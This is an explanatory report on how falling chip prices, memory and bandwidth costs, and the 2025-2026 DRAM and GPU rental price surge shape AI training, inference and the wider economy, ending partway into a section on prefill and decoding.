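# How falling hardware costs affect progress in AI research and in other industries

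## How cheaper hardware can reach AI research and the wider economy

The price of a given amount of computing has fallen for decades. Cheaper chips can let artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build larger systems and test more ideas for the same money. Much of the rest of the economy also relies on computing, from bank ledgers to weather forecasts, so firms outside AI can run their software for less. It is hard to tell how large these effects are, because chips, budgets and research methods have all changed at once, and many statistics mix them together.

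### Models, training and inference

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. To find good weights, developers train the model. They give it examples, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeat this a huge number of times. In the largest projects, the main stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. After training comes inference, in which chips use the weights to compute an answer when somebody asks the model a question.

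*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a running cost. A developer pays for training once and can then copy the weights to any number of machines, but every answer requires additional computing. Newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing per question.

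Nearly all of this work consists of adding and multiplying decimal numbers. Each of these operations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers measure the size of a job in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chip makers tend to write the speed as FLOPS, which causes a lot of confusion. Researchers call the amount of calculation a task takes "compute".

### What a chip supplies

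A chip buyer gets memory and memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. Memory limits how much data the chip can keep close at hand, and bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data between that memory and the units that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA (2023) lists the H100, a chip that many laboratories have used to train AI, as having 80 gigabytes of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and roughly 990 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI. The headline figure for arithmetic is double that, but it applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.

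Reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds, in which time the arithmetic units could carry out about 24 trillion operations. To keep them busy, a program has to do about 300 operations on every byte it fetches. A program that does fewer is limited by how fast data arrives, so faster arithmetic would not help it. The price of computing therefore combines the prices of arithmetic, memory and bandwidth, which need not fall together.

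### Better chips, cheaper chips and more money

Suppose a laboratory can buy 100 chips for $3 million and wants twice the computing power. It could get this for the same $3 million if next year's chip is twice as fast at the same price, or if the price of the current chip falls from $30,000 to $15,000. It could also spend $6 million. People call all three growth in computing, but computing becomes cheaper only in the first two.

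Price-performance is the computing performance that an inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. It improves when chips get faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. A chip that is twice as fast but also costs twice as much leaves it unchanged. The difference between better chips and better price-performance matters in practice, because rental prices for AI chips rose steeply in 2026 while the chips kept improving.

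Spending and price-performance combine in a simple identity:

compute = dollars spent × compute per dollar

An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which *GATE* converts into about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per year for each dollar of purchase price. At that rate, $3 million buys 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year if the chips never idle. Doubling either the budget or the price-performance raises the total to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and doubling both raises it to 12 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Real clusters provide less compute per dollar because the money must also cover cooling, networks, electricity and staff.

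The identity is true by definition, so it is not evidence of what caused what. The two factors also affect each other. Cheaper chips may lead firms to spend more, and heavy spending may make chips more expensive. *GATE* includes the second effect by assuming that the cost of adding compute rises more than proportionally when buyers expand quickly, because a new chip factory takes around two years to start production.

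Even so, the identity helps with rough accounting. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an estimate that the price-performance of the graphics chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or roughly 40% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cheaper hardware can directly account for only a small part of that growth, and larger budgets had to supply most of the rest. This accounting can't show whether firms would have raised their budgets as much if chips had not kept getting cheaper.

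Reported price declines can also be misleading. Pilz and colleagues report that prices of Intel's processors fell 42% a year from 2004 to 2013 while performance rose 29% a year, as though these were separate gains. But a $300 processor whose price fell 42% a year would have cost about $2 after nine years, and Intel's processors never got anywhere near that. The 42% is almost certainly the decline in the price of a fixed amount of performance, which already includes the improvement in the chips.

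### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz and colleagues. If hardware price-performance doubled every two years, better hardware alone would have reduced the cost to about $250. Most of the remaining fiftyfold reduction presumably came from better training methods.

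Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given performance. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute, so a method that needs a third as much is three times as efficient. They note that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 on one simple measure, based on the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

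Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 units of compute, and new chips then let it buy 200 units for the same money. Its researchers also find a method that gets the old results with a third of the compute. The 200 units now do what 600 would have done before, so doubling the hardware and tripling algorithmic efficiency has multiplied effective compute by six. The factor of three is the algorithm's compute-equivalent gain, which is how much the laboratory would have had to multiply its compute to get the same benefit without the new method.

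Effective compute is the product of hardware and algorithmic efficiency, but *GATE* points out that improvements in the two take effect at different speeds. Better software improves every chip a laboratory already owns, while better hardware helps only as the laboratory buys new chips. For a laboratory with 1,000 chips, a threefold better method triples effective compute at once. If the laboratory instead replaces 300 of those chips this year with ones that are twice as fast, its effective compute rises by 30%.

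### Can hardware and software replace each other?

In February 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published a short agenda called *Research topic: Hardware, software and AI*. The group asked whether hardware and software can substitute for each other, how much a little more of either adds to AI performance, and whether hardware progress speeds up software progress. Little work existed on these questions. The group wanted answers because they would show whether people should forecast AI from hardware trends, as many did and others refused to do.

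AI Impacts proposed taking a problem that AI researchers worked on in the 1980s and solving it again with modern methods on 1980s machines. Another proposed project was to have students who knew only the old methods work on such a problem with modern machines. AI Impacts guessed that each project would take 2,000 hours, compared with 20 hours for interviews with researchers.

The agenda drew on a picture that its co-founder Katja Grace had set out days earlier in *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015), using the board game Go as an example. MoGo, a strong program, could reach a certain playing strength with enough hardware for 64 simulated games. FatMan, a weak one, reached the same strength with enough for 1,024, though each of its simulations probably took less hardware. On a graph with hardware on one axis and software quality on the other, a line can join all the combinations that play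 equally well. Economists call this an indifference curve, because someone who cares only about the result has no reason to prefer one point on it to another.

The shape of the curve affects how well chip prices predict the future of AI. If it takes a huge improvement in software to replace a small amount of hardware, then hardware largely decides when a given ability arrives, and chip prices are a good guide. They are a poor guide if a small improvement in software can replace a lot of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either shape, and had seen suitable data only for parts of chess and Go.

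Effective compute assumes that only the product of hardware quantity and software quality matters. Under that assumption, six units of hardware with software of quality one perform the same as three units with quality two or one unit with quality six. Doubling software quality always makes up for halving the hardware, however little hardware remains. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly one for a simple product. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits the result.

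AI Impacts found the picture plausible but listed ways it could fail. "Hardware" and "software" might not be measurable well enough for a given level of each to produce a stable level of performance. Other factors, such as the training data or the exact kind of improvement, might matter as much. Results might differ between problems and between ways of scoring them. The curves might be too irregular to reason with. The achievable combinations of hardware and software might form a complicated region instead of a rectangle that grows as each input improves.

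Some of these doubts have held up better than others. Researchers can now predict a language model's performance fairly closely from the compute used to train it, which answers much of the worry about measurement. Data remains a problem, and *GATE* lists the omission of data among its limitations. The worry about awkward combinations looks strongest today. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it extrapolates to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

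Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for what this could mean. Let *A* stand for the quality of the algorithms, *T* for training compute and *C* for the capability of the model:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *A* and *T* both at 2, capability is 4. Tripling *A*, the quality of the algorithms, leaves capability at 4, where a simple product would give 12. If *T* also rises to 6, capability rises to 36. The indifference curve on Grace's diagram now stops at a minimum amount of hardware, below which no software is good enough.

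Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less gloomy reading. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large runs because compute kept growing and they had little reason to look for others. Under a lasting shortage, they might find methods that suit small runs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) similarly argues from history that research ideas often win because they fit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. If so, hardware partly determines which algorithms people discover, and the question of substitution can't be separated from whether hardware progress speeds up software progress.

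### The routes from cheaper chips to results

Larger training runs are the most direct route. The same budget buys more FLOP, and more FLOP generally produces a better model.

Cheaper chips also let researchers run more experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers have to test a new method before they can trust it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep their model simple. If even a weaker version of this assumption is right, hardware deserves some of the credit for progress usually attributed to software.

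Cheaper hardware also makes existing algorithms useful when they work well only at large scale, including some that looked pointless in small tests.

For people who use AI but don't build it, cheaper hardware matters because it lowers the cost of running AI models (inference). A provider can then cut its prices, keep the savings, or let the model work longer on each question. Revenue from users can also pay for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues model as a feedback loop from economic output to AI capability.

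Cheaper computing also helps industries that use no AI. Airline booking systems, engineers' crash simulations and film studios' animation all gained from better chips long before people used chatbots. How much such an industry gains depends on the share of its costs that goes to computing, and on whether cheap computing can take over any of the work that people and other machines still do.

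## How the prices of compute, memory and bandwidth have moved

The measured price of computing depends on how fast an analyst decides a chip really is, what kind of arithmetic they count and which price they use. A seller's asking price, the price a large customer pays and the hourly rent can differ widely. These choices can change the result by as much as a year or two of progress does.

### How analysts measure price-performance

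Most studies take a chip's speed from its specification sheet. That figure is a peak that real programs rarely reach, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other chips. For example, a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s might average 400 trillion during a training run, or 40% of its listed speed. Researchers use the peak because manufacturers publish it for nearly every chip. It gives accurate growth rates as long as real programs reach the same share of the peak on each generation of chips, but it exaggerates progress if newer chips spend more of their time waiting.

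Differences in number format also make chip speeds hard to compare. A chip can store a decimal number in 64 bits, 32, 16 or fewer. Shorter numbers are less precise, but halving the length usually doubles the operations per second, so a manufacturer can make progress look faster by quoting each new chip's speed in a shorter format than the last. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a popular claim about the speed of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticize the claim for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, which they find nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

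Epoch AI corrects for number format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second then scores the same as one that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but NVIDIA's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. A score based on its 4-bit speed therefore overstates its performance for anyone who needs more precision. Epoch AI's score for the closely related GB300 appears to be based on 4-bit speed.

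Most AI chips have no official list price, so Epoch AI uses reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. It estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For each other chip, it uses the same price for all years, so its estimates don't reflect any later discount or surcharge.

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheap. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but an outside customer would also have to pay Google's profit margin.

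Many users rent chips instead of buying them. An hour's rent also has to cover a share of the server, the building, the electricity and the staff, so it reflects more than the price of the chip. The purchase price of a chip bought in 2023 is fixed, but its rent can still change every month. On the same day, the same chip can have an advertised hourly rate, a lower rate under a one-year contract, and a spot price, which is the price of spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice.

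### Decades of falling prices

AI Impacts estimated in 2019 that the computing a dollar buys on ordinary processors (CPUs) had grown tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, or about 35% a year. Other estimates vary a lot. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that it doubled every 1.6 years, or more than 50% a year, but he counted processor instructions rather than decimal operations.

An earlier study by Epoch AI covered 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means it grew about 33% a year. For the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. The second figure looks like the source of the two-year doubling time that Pilz and colleagues cite, but Epoch AI thought two years was too optimistic and settled on about two and a half. AI laboratories may have moved to better GPUs as their budgets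 grew, which would make the chips they used improve faster than chips in general. With only 26 models, the difference could also be chance.

Memory prices fell at a similar pace for a long time. AI Impacts found in 2020 that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had fallen tenfold about every five years since 1957, or 37% a year. After 2010 the decline slowed to about 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes roughly 14 years.

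DRAM prices have never fallen smoothly. One supplier's DRAM is much like another's, and new factories take years to build, so the industry swings between gluts and shortages. At the peak of the 2018 boom, server memory cost about $1 per gigabit, or $8 per gigabyte. At other times DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* attributes both figures to the market research firm Counterpoint Research.

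### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The older GPU trends count every model once, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. Epoch AI's newer analysis asks what buyers actually got for their money. For each quarter it adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divides by all the dollars spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold of chip *i*) ÷ Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold of chip *i*)

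Suppose an old chip costs $10 and scores 10 for performance, while a new one costs $20 and scores 40. In one quarter, customers buy 100 old chips and 10 new ones. They get 1,400 points of performance for $1,200, or 1.17 per dollar. In the next quarter, they buy 10 old chips and 100 new ones, and get 4,100 points for $2,100, or 1.95 per dollar. Average performance per dollar has risen by two thirds, although neither chip has become faster or cheaper.

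Real chips followed a very similar pattern. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all the growth came in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew about 6% a year, and buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory. Then NVIDIA began to sell its next generation, Blackwell, and average performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as customers switched. The following figures, calculated from Epoch AI's sales estimates, show the change.

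| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share of spending on Blackwell (GB200, GB300) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 63% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Q2 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. It is also roughly 200 times as fast, so a given amount of computing has become far cheaper.

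Epoch AI's chip-by-chip trend is slower, at about 37% a year. It counts an improvement from the day a chip is released, while the spending-weighted average reflects it only when buyers switch. This difference in timing should matter little over several decades, but it matters a great deal over three years, because the period contains almost all of one jump in the average. The jump seemed nearly over by the last quarter of 2025, when the average rose by less than 3%.

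The 49% figure is not good evidence that hardware progress has sped up. Its confidence interval extends down to 36%, and a simple comparison of the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The series also stops at the end of 2025, before the steepest increases in the prices of memory and rented chips.

### Arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory

Epoch AI's score measures only arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT also looked at memory and bandwidth. They collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, along with launch prices where they could find them. They then fitted a constant growth rate to each feature, once for the fastest chip of each year and once for the whole range.

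| Feature | Fastest chip of each year | All data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 69% a year | 62% a year |
| Memory size | 30% a year | about 23% a year |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% a year | about 23% a year |
| Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 23% a year | 15% a year |
| Power consumption | 9% a year | 5% a year |

At the rates for the fastest chips, arithmetic increases about 190-fold in ten years and bandwidth 13-fold, while the price rises nearly eightfold. A dollar then buys 24 times as much arithmetic but only 1.7 times as much bandwidth.

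For the fastest chips, arithmetic per dollar therefore grew about 37% a year, the same as Epoch AI's chip-by-chip trend. Memory size per dollar grew 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6%. Adjusting for inflation would add a couple of percentage points to each figure, but memory and bandwidth would still have grown much more slowly than arithmetic. Anyone whose programs spend most of their time moving data has gained much less from new chips than the arithmetic trend suggests.

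Part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from changes that NVIDIA can't repeat. In 2016 it added circuits for 16-bit numbers, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for the matrix multiplications that AI uses. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Memory also had a one-off improvement in 2016, when NVIDIA moved its data-centre chips to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor.

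The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, has also lagged. It grew 41% a year among the top chips, but has fallen since the H100 came out in 2022. NVIDIA has been giving chip space to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI developers want.

### Memory prices turn upward

Memory prices stopped falling and began to rise in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices* traces the rise to the first half of that year, when manufacturers discontinued some older types of DRAM and buyers ran short. The increases then spread to all ordinary DRAM. Suppliers had almost run out of stock by late November, according to *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) by the market research firm TrendForce.

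Worldwide DRAM sales were $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. They grew 29.4% in the next quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, which also cited a forecast that the price of ordinary DRAM would nearly double in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, sales grew another 59.5% while shipments increased only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported sales of $192.6 billion for the third quarter, which is more than four and a half times the level of a year earlier.

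Counterpoint Research's estimate for the same quarter is close to this, with revenue up 369% from a year earlier and shipments up about 4%. Earning 4.69 times the revenue on 1.04 times the memory suggests that the average price was about 4.5 times as high.

This calculation is wrong because the 4% is growth since the previous quarter. *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), reports it that way. Quarterly and annual growth rates can differ a lot. Shipments of flash memory, which computers use for storage, grew 6% from the previous quarter but 14% from a year earlier, according to Choi (2026) in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*.

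The best available substitute for a yearly shipment figure is a Counterpoint Research forecast, reported by SemiMedia, that DRAM output would grow about 24% in 2026. If shipments grew that much in the year to the third quarter, the 4.69-fold rise in revenue implies that the average price rose about 3.8-fold (4.69 ÷ 1.24), so DRAM probably cost around four times as much per gigabyte as a year before. The average price had reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte.

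An average like this also depends on which products people buy. Suppose ordinary DRAM costs 40 cents per gigabit and HBM costs $1.60. If HBM makes up a tenth of the gigabits shipped, the average is 52 cents. If its share grows to a fifth, the average rises 23% to 64 cents, even though neither price has changed.

Revenue from different types of DRAM grew at very different rates in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). Revenue from DDR, the type used in servers and desktop computers, rose 500%, and revenue from LPDDR, the low-power type used in phones, rose nearly 400%. Revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only about doubled, so its share of the total shrank.

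High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became cheaper for a while. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reported that its average price in the second quarter of 2026 was lower than a year earlier, because an existing generation was losing value and the next one, HBM4, was late to launch. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), HBM was selling at nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM, although it is much harder to make.

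The fourfold average therefore understates the price increase for ordinary memory. The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The average overstates how much HBM prices had risen by then. HBM may be catching up, since Counterpoint Research's MS Hwang expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, 80 gigabytes, the amount in an H100, would cost about $2,560.

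### Why memory ran short

The earlier slump is part of the explanation. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*. Companies with that much unsold stock have little reason to build new factories, so memory makers were probably badly prepared when demand rose sharply.

Then AI companies began to buy memory in huge quantities. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes the shortage mainly to their demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A gigabyte of HBM takes up more factory capacity than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so manufacturers that switch production to HBM make less memory overall.

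HBM can't fully explain the rise in memory prices, because ordinary DRAM prices rose more. Counterpoint Research points to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running other software. Much of this work happens on CPUs, which use ordinary DRAM. According to Counterpoint, AI data centres now have two GPUs for every CPU, down from four. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems have up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM per CPU, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. This explanation fits TrendForce's view that prices rose in the third quarter mainly because North American cloud companies ordered server memory beyond what they had secured in multi-year contracts.

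Supply can't respond quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) that Counterpoint Research expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028. Until then, manufacturers can get more out of existing factories. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38 Supply Bombs Demand Doubts* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, sooner than its analysts had previously thought. They still consider a gradual fall in prices unlikely for at least a year and a half because of the long-term contracts.

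Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that people in the industry expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. A fall of that size in total output looks very unlikely, and is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that shipments will grow in the fourth quarter. Han's sources may be customers without long-term contracts, who have to share whatever supply the cloud companies leave.

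Memory is in short supply, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that capacity was also tight at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's processors. A bottleneck at any step of production delays the finished AI chip, because one factory makes the processor, another makes the HBM, and a packaging plant then joins them.

### Memory costs less to make and more to buy

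The cost of making each bit of memory has continued to fall, as TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) points out, even though selling prices have risen for every type of DRAM. TechInsights expects the industry to earn $1.6 trillion in operating profit on sales of $2 trillion between 2026 and 2028, or about 80 cents on every dollar of sales.

Margins can get that high when prices rise and production costs don't. For example, if a gigabit costs 30 cents to make, the manufacturer's margin is 40% at a price of 50 cents and 84% at $1.90. Samsung, the largest DRAM supplier, made a record operating profit of about $80 billion across its businesses in the third quarter of 2026.

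Manufacturing technology limits how low the price of memory can go, and supply and demand determine how far above that limit it is. For decades, competition passed most of the savings from better manufacturing on to customers. In 2026, however, prices rose while costs fell. When prices are this far above costs, they can fall a long way without any engineering progress if new factories open or demand weakens. Howell mentions the risk that the industry will end up with too much capacity.

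By late 2026 the increases had begun to slow. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the memory customers buy, and phone and PC makers, which have had to raise their own prices, can't absorb much higher memory costs. TrendForce still expects increases to accelerate again in early 2027.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and 68% in 2027. If a company spends $100 million on equipment, including $47 million on memory, the same equipment would cost about $65 million if memory were a quarter of the price. The 2027 figure is a forecast that assumes prices stay high, but even the 2026 share means that a large part of the growth in AI spending goes to higher prices rather than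 more hardware.

NVIDIA's prices also include a large margin. Epoch AI says this is why the average AI chip offers less performance per dollar than some chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Published price-performance trends track market prices, so they can't separate the effects of better engineering from those of changes in sellers' pricing power.

### Renting a chip in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so renters got 28% less computing per dollar. Until late 2025, most people in the business had expected H100 rents to keep falling, because they thought customers would leave the older chips for Blackwell chips, which give more computing per dollar.

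Newer chips were scarce too. Customers competed to pay $14 an hour for spot capacity on a B200, a Blackwell chip, at Amazon's cloud service. A full year at that rate would cost more than $120,000 per chip. This is an extreme case, because spot prices react quickly and few customers would pay them for a year, but it shows how desperate some buyers had become. When SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s, a small order by industry standards, half of the providers it asked were sold out.

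Rising memory prices account for part of the increase. According to SemiAnalysis, the companies that assemble AI servers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some data-centre operators could no longer expect a good return on new servers, so they delayed or abandoned projects, which kept chips off the rental market. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026) also lists Amazon's GPU services among the products whose prices rose because of memory.

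Demand increased at the same time, which SemiAnalysis attributes mostly to AI agents, especially for writing software, and to image and video generation. AI laboratories kept their old chips by renewing contracts, in some cases at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. A chip normally loses value as better ones appear, but in a shortage its rent depends on what customers would pay to avoid going without, and its age matters much less. Cloud companies also feared higher prices and rushed to secure hardware early, which tightened supply further.

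SemiAnalysis bases its price on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual deals. It has a financial interest in the market because it arranges some of those deals and sells detailed price data to investors. Still, later figures from elsewhere show the same trend. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026, down 1.8% in a week but up 4.6% over 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers a different mix of rentals from the SemiAnalysis survey, so the two can't be joined into one series.

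In the same week, the median of 36 advertised rates for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the index of completed rentals. Part of that gap reflects differences in the rentals covered, rather than discounts off the advertised rates. The index gives more weight to large rentals, which tend to get better terms, while the advertised rates are for chips on demand, with no commitment. Providers also rarely change their advertised rates, and usually do so only when most of their chips are idle or when they have none left. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that on-demand chips of every type were sold out, so many of the advertised prices were for chips that nobody could rent.

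## When memory or bandwidth, and not arithmetic, sets the limit

Arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory bandwidth, so how much an AI developer gains from new chips depends on which of the two limits the work. The limit differs between training a model and running one, and even between processing a user's question and generating the reply.

### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out which resource sets the limit:

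attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. A program that does two operations on every byte it fetches can therefore reach at most 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of the peak. The attainable speed rises in proportion to the operations done per byte, reaches the peak at about 590, and then stays flat.

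It has become harder for programs to use all of a chip's arithmetic capacity. At the growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's chips, the number of operations a program must do per byte to use that full capacity grows by about 30% a year. Moving data also now uses more energy than computing, according to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026).

### One user and a 70-billion-parameter model

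A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It must finish each token before starting the next, and each token requires all of the model's weights, also known as parameters.

When a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, runs on a single H100, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes to write one token. This takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the token needs 140 billion operations. At peak speed, these take 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

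Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would save at most 0.04 of the roughly 21 milliseconds each token takes, while doubling its bandwidth would raise output from about 48 tokens per second to 96. If the price of arithmetic halved and the price of bandwidth stayed the same, this user's answers would cost almost as much as before.

### Serving many users at once

Very few companies run a chip for only one user. The parameters are the same for everyone, so the chip can read them once and use them to write a token for each of several users, which engineers call batching. With 10 users, the reading still takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.7. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 300 users. Until then, additional users add almost no time, and faster arithmetic becomes useful only with more users than that.

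An H100 would run out of memory long before it reached 300 users, because each conversation needs its own space. A model uses the earlier text, known as the context, to write each token. To avoid reprocessing that text, it stores intermediate results called keys and values for each earlier token. This key-value cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip has to read it for every new token.

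Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. The cache takes up about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the parameters fill 70 of them, so the remaining 10 can hold the caches for only seven such conversations. The caches for 300 conversations would need almost 400 gigabytes.

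The table compares this chip with an H200 and with a group of eight linked H100s that share one copy of the parameters. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as this chip but has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The calculation leaves out the time the chips need to communicate and assumes they can fill their memory completely.

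| Hardware | Conversations at once | Time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, one user | 1 | 21 ms | 47 |
| One H100, memory full | 7 | 24 ms | 300 |
| One H200, memory full | 54 | 29 ms | 1,800 |
| Eight linked H100s, memory full | 434 | 24 ms | 2,300 |

The H200 produces six times as many tokens as the H100, although its arithmetic is no faster. Its memory is only 76% larger, but the model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes on either chip, so the space left for conversations grows from 10 gigabytes to 71. Linking eight H100s helps even more, because each chip stores and reads only an eighth of the parameters.

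Batching makes each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes test results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system of 72 linked chips. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 for each user, and for one request in ten the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive. A provider can therefore lower its costs by giving users slower service, so any claim about how many tokens a chip produces needs to include each user's speed.

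### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first processes the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer, a stage called decoding. During prefill it already has the whole prompt, so it can work on thousands of tokens in parallel and use each parameter thousands of times after reading it once.

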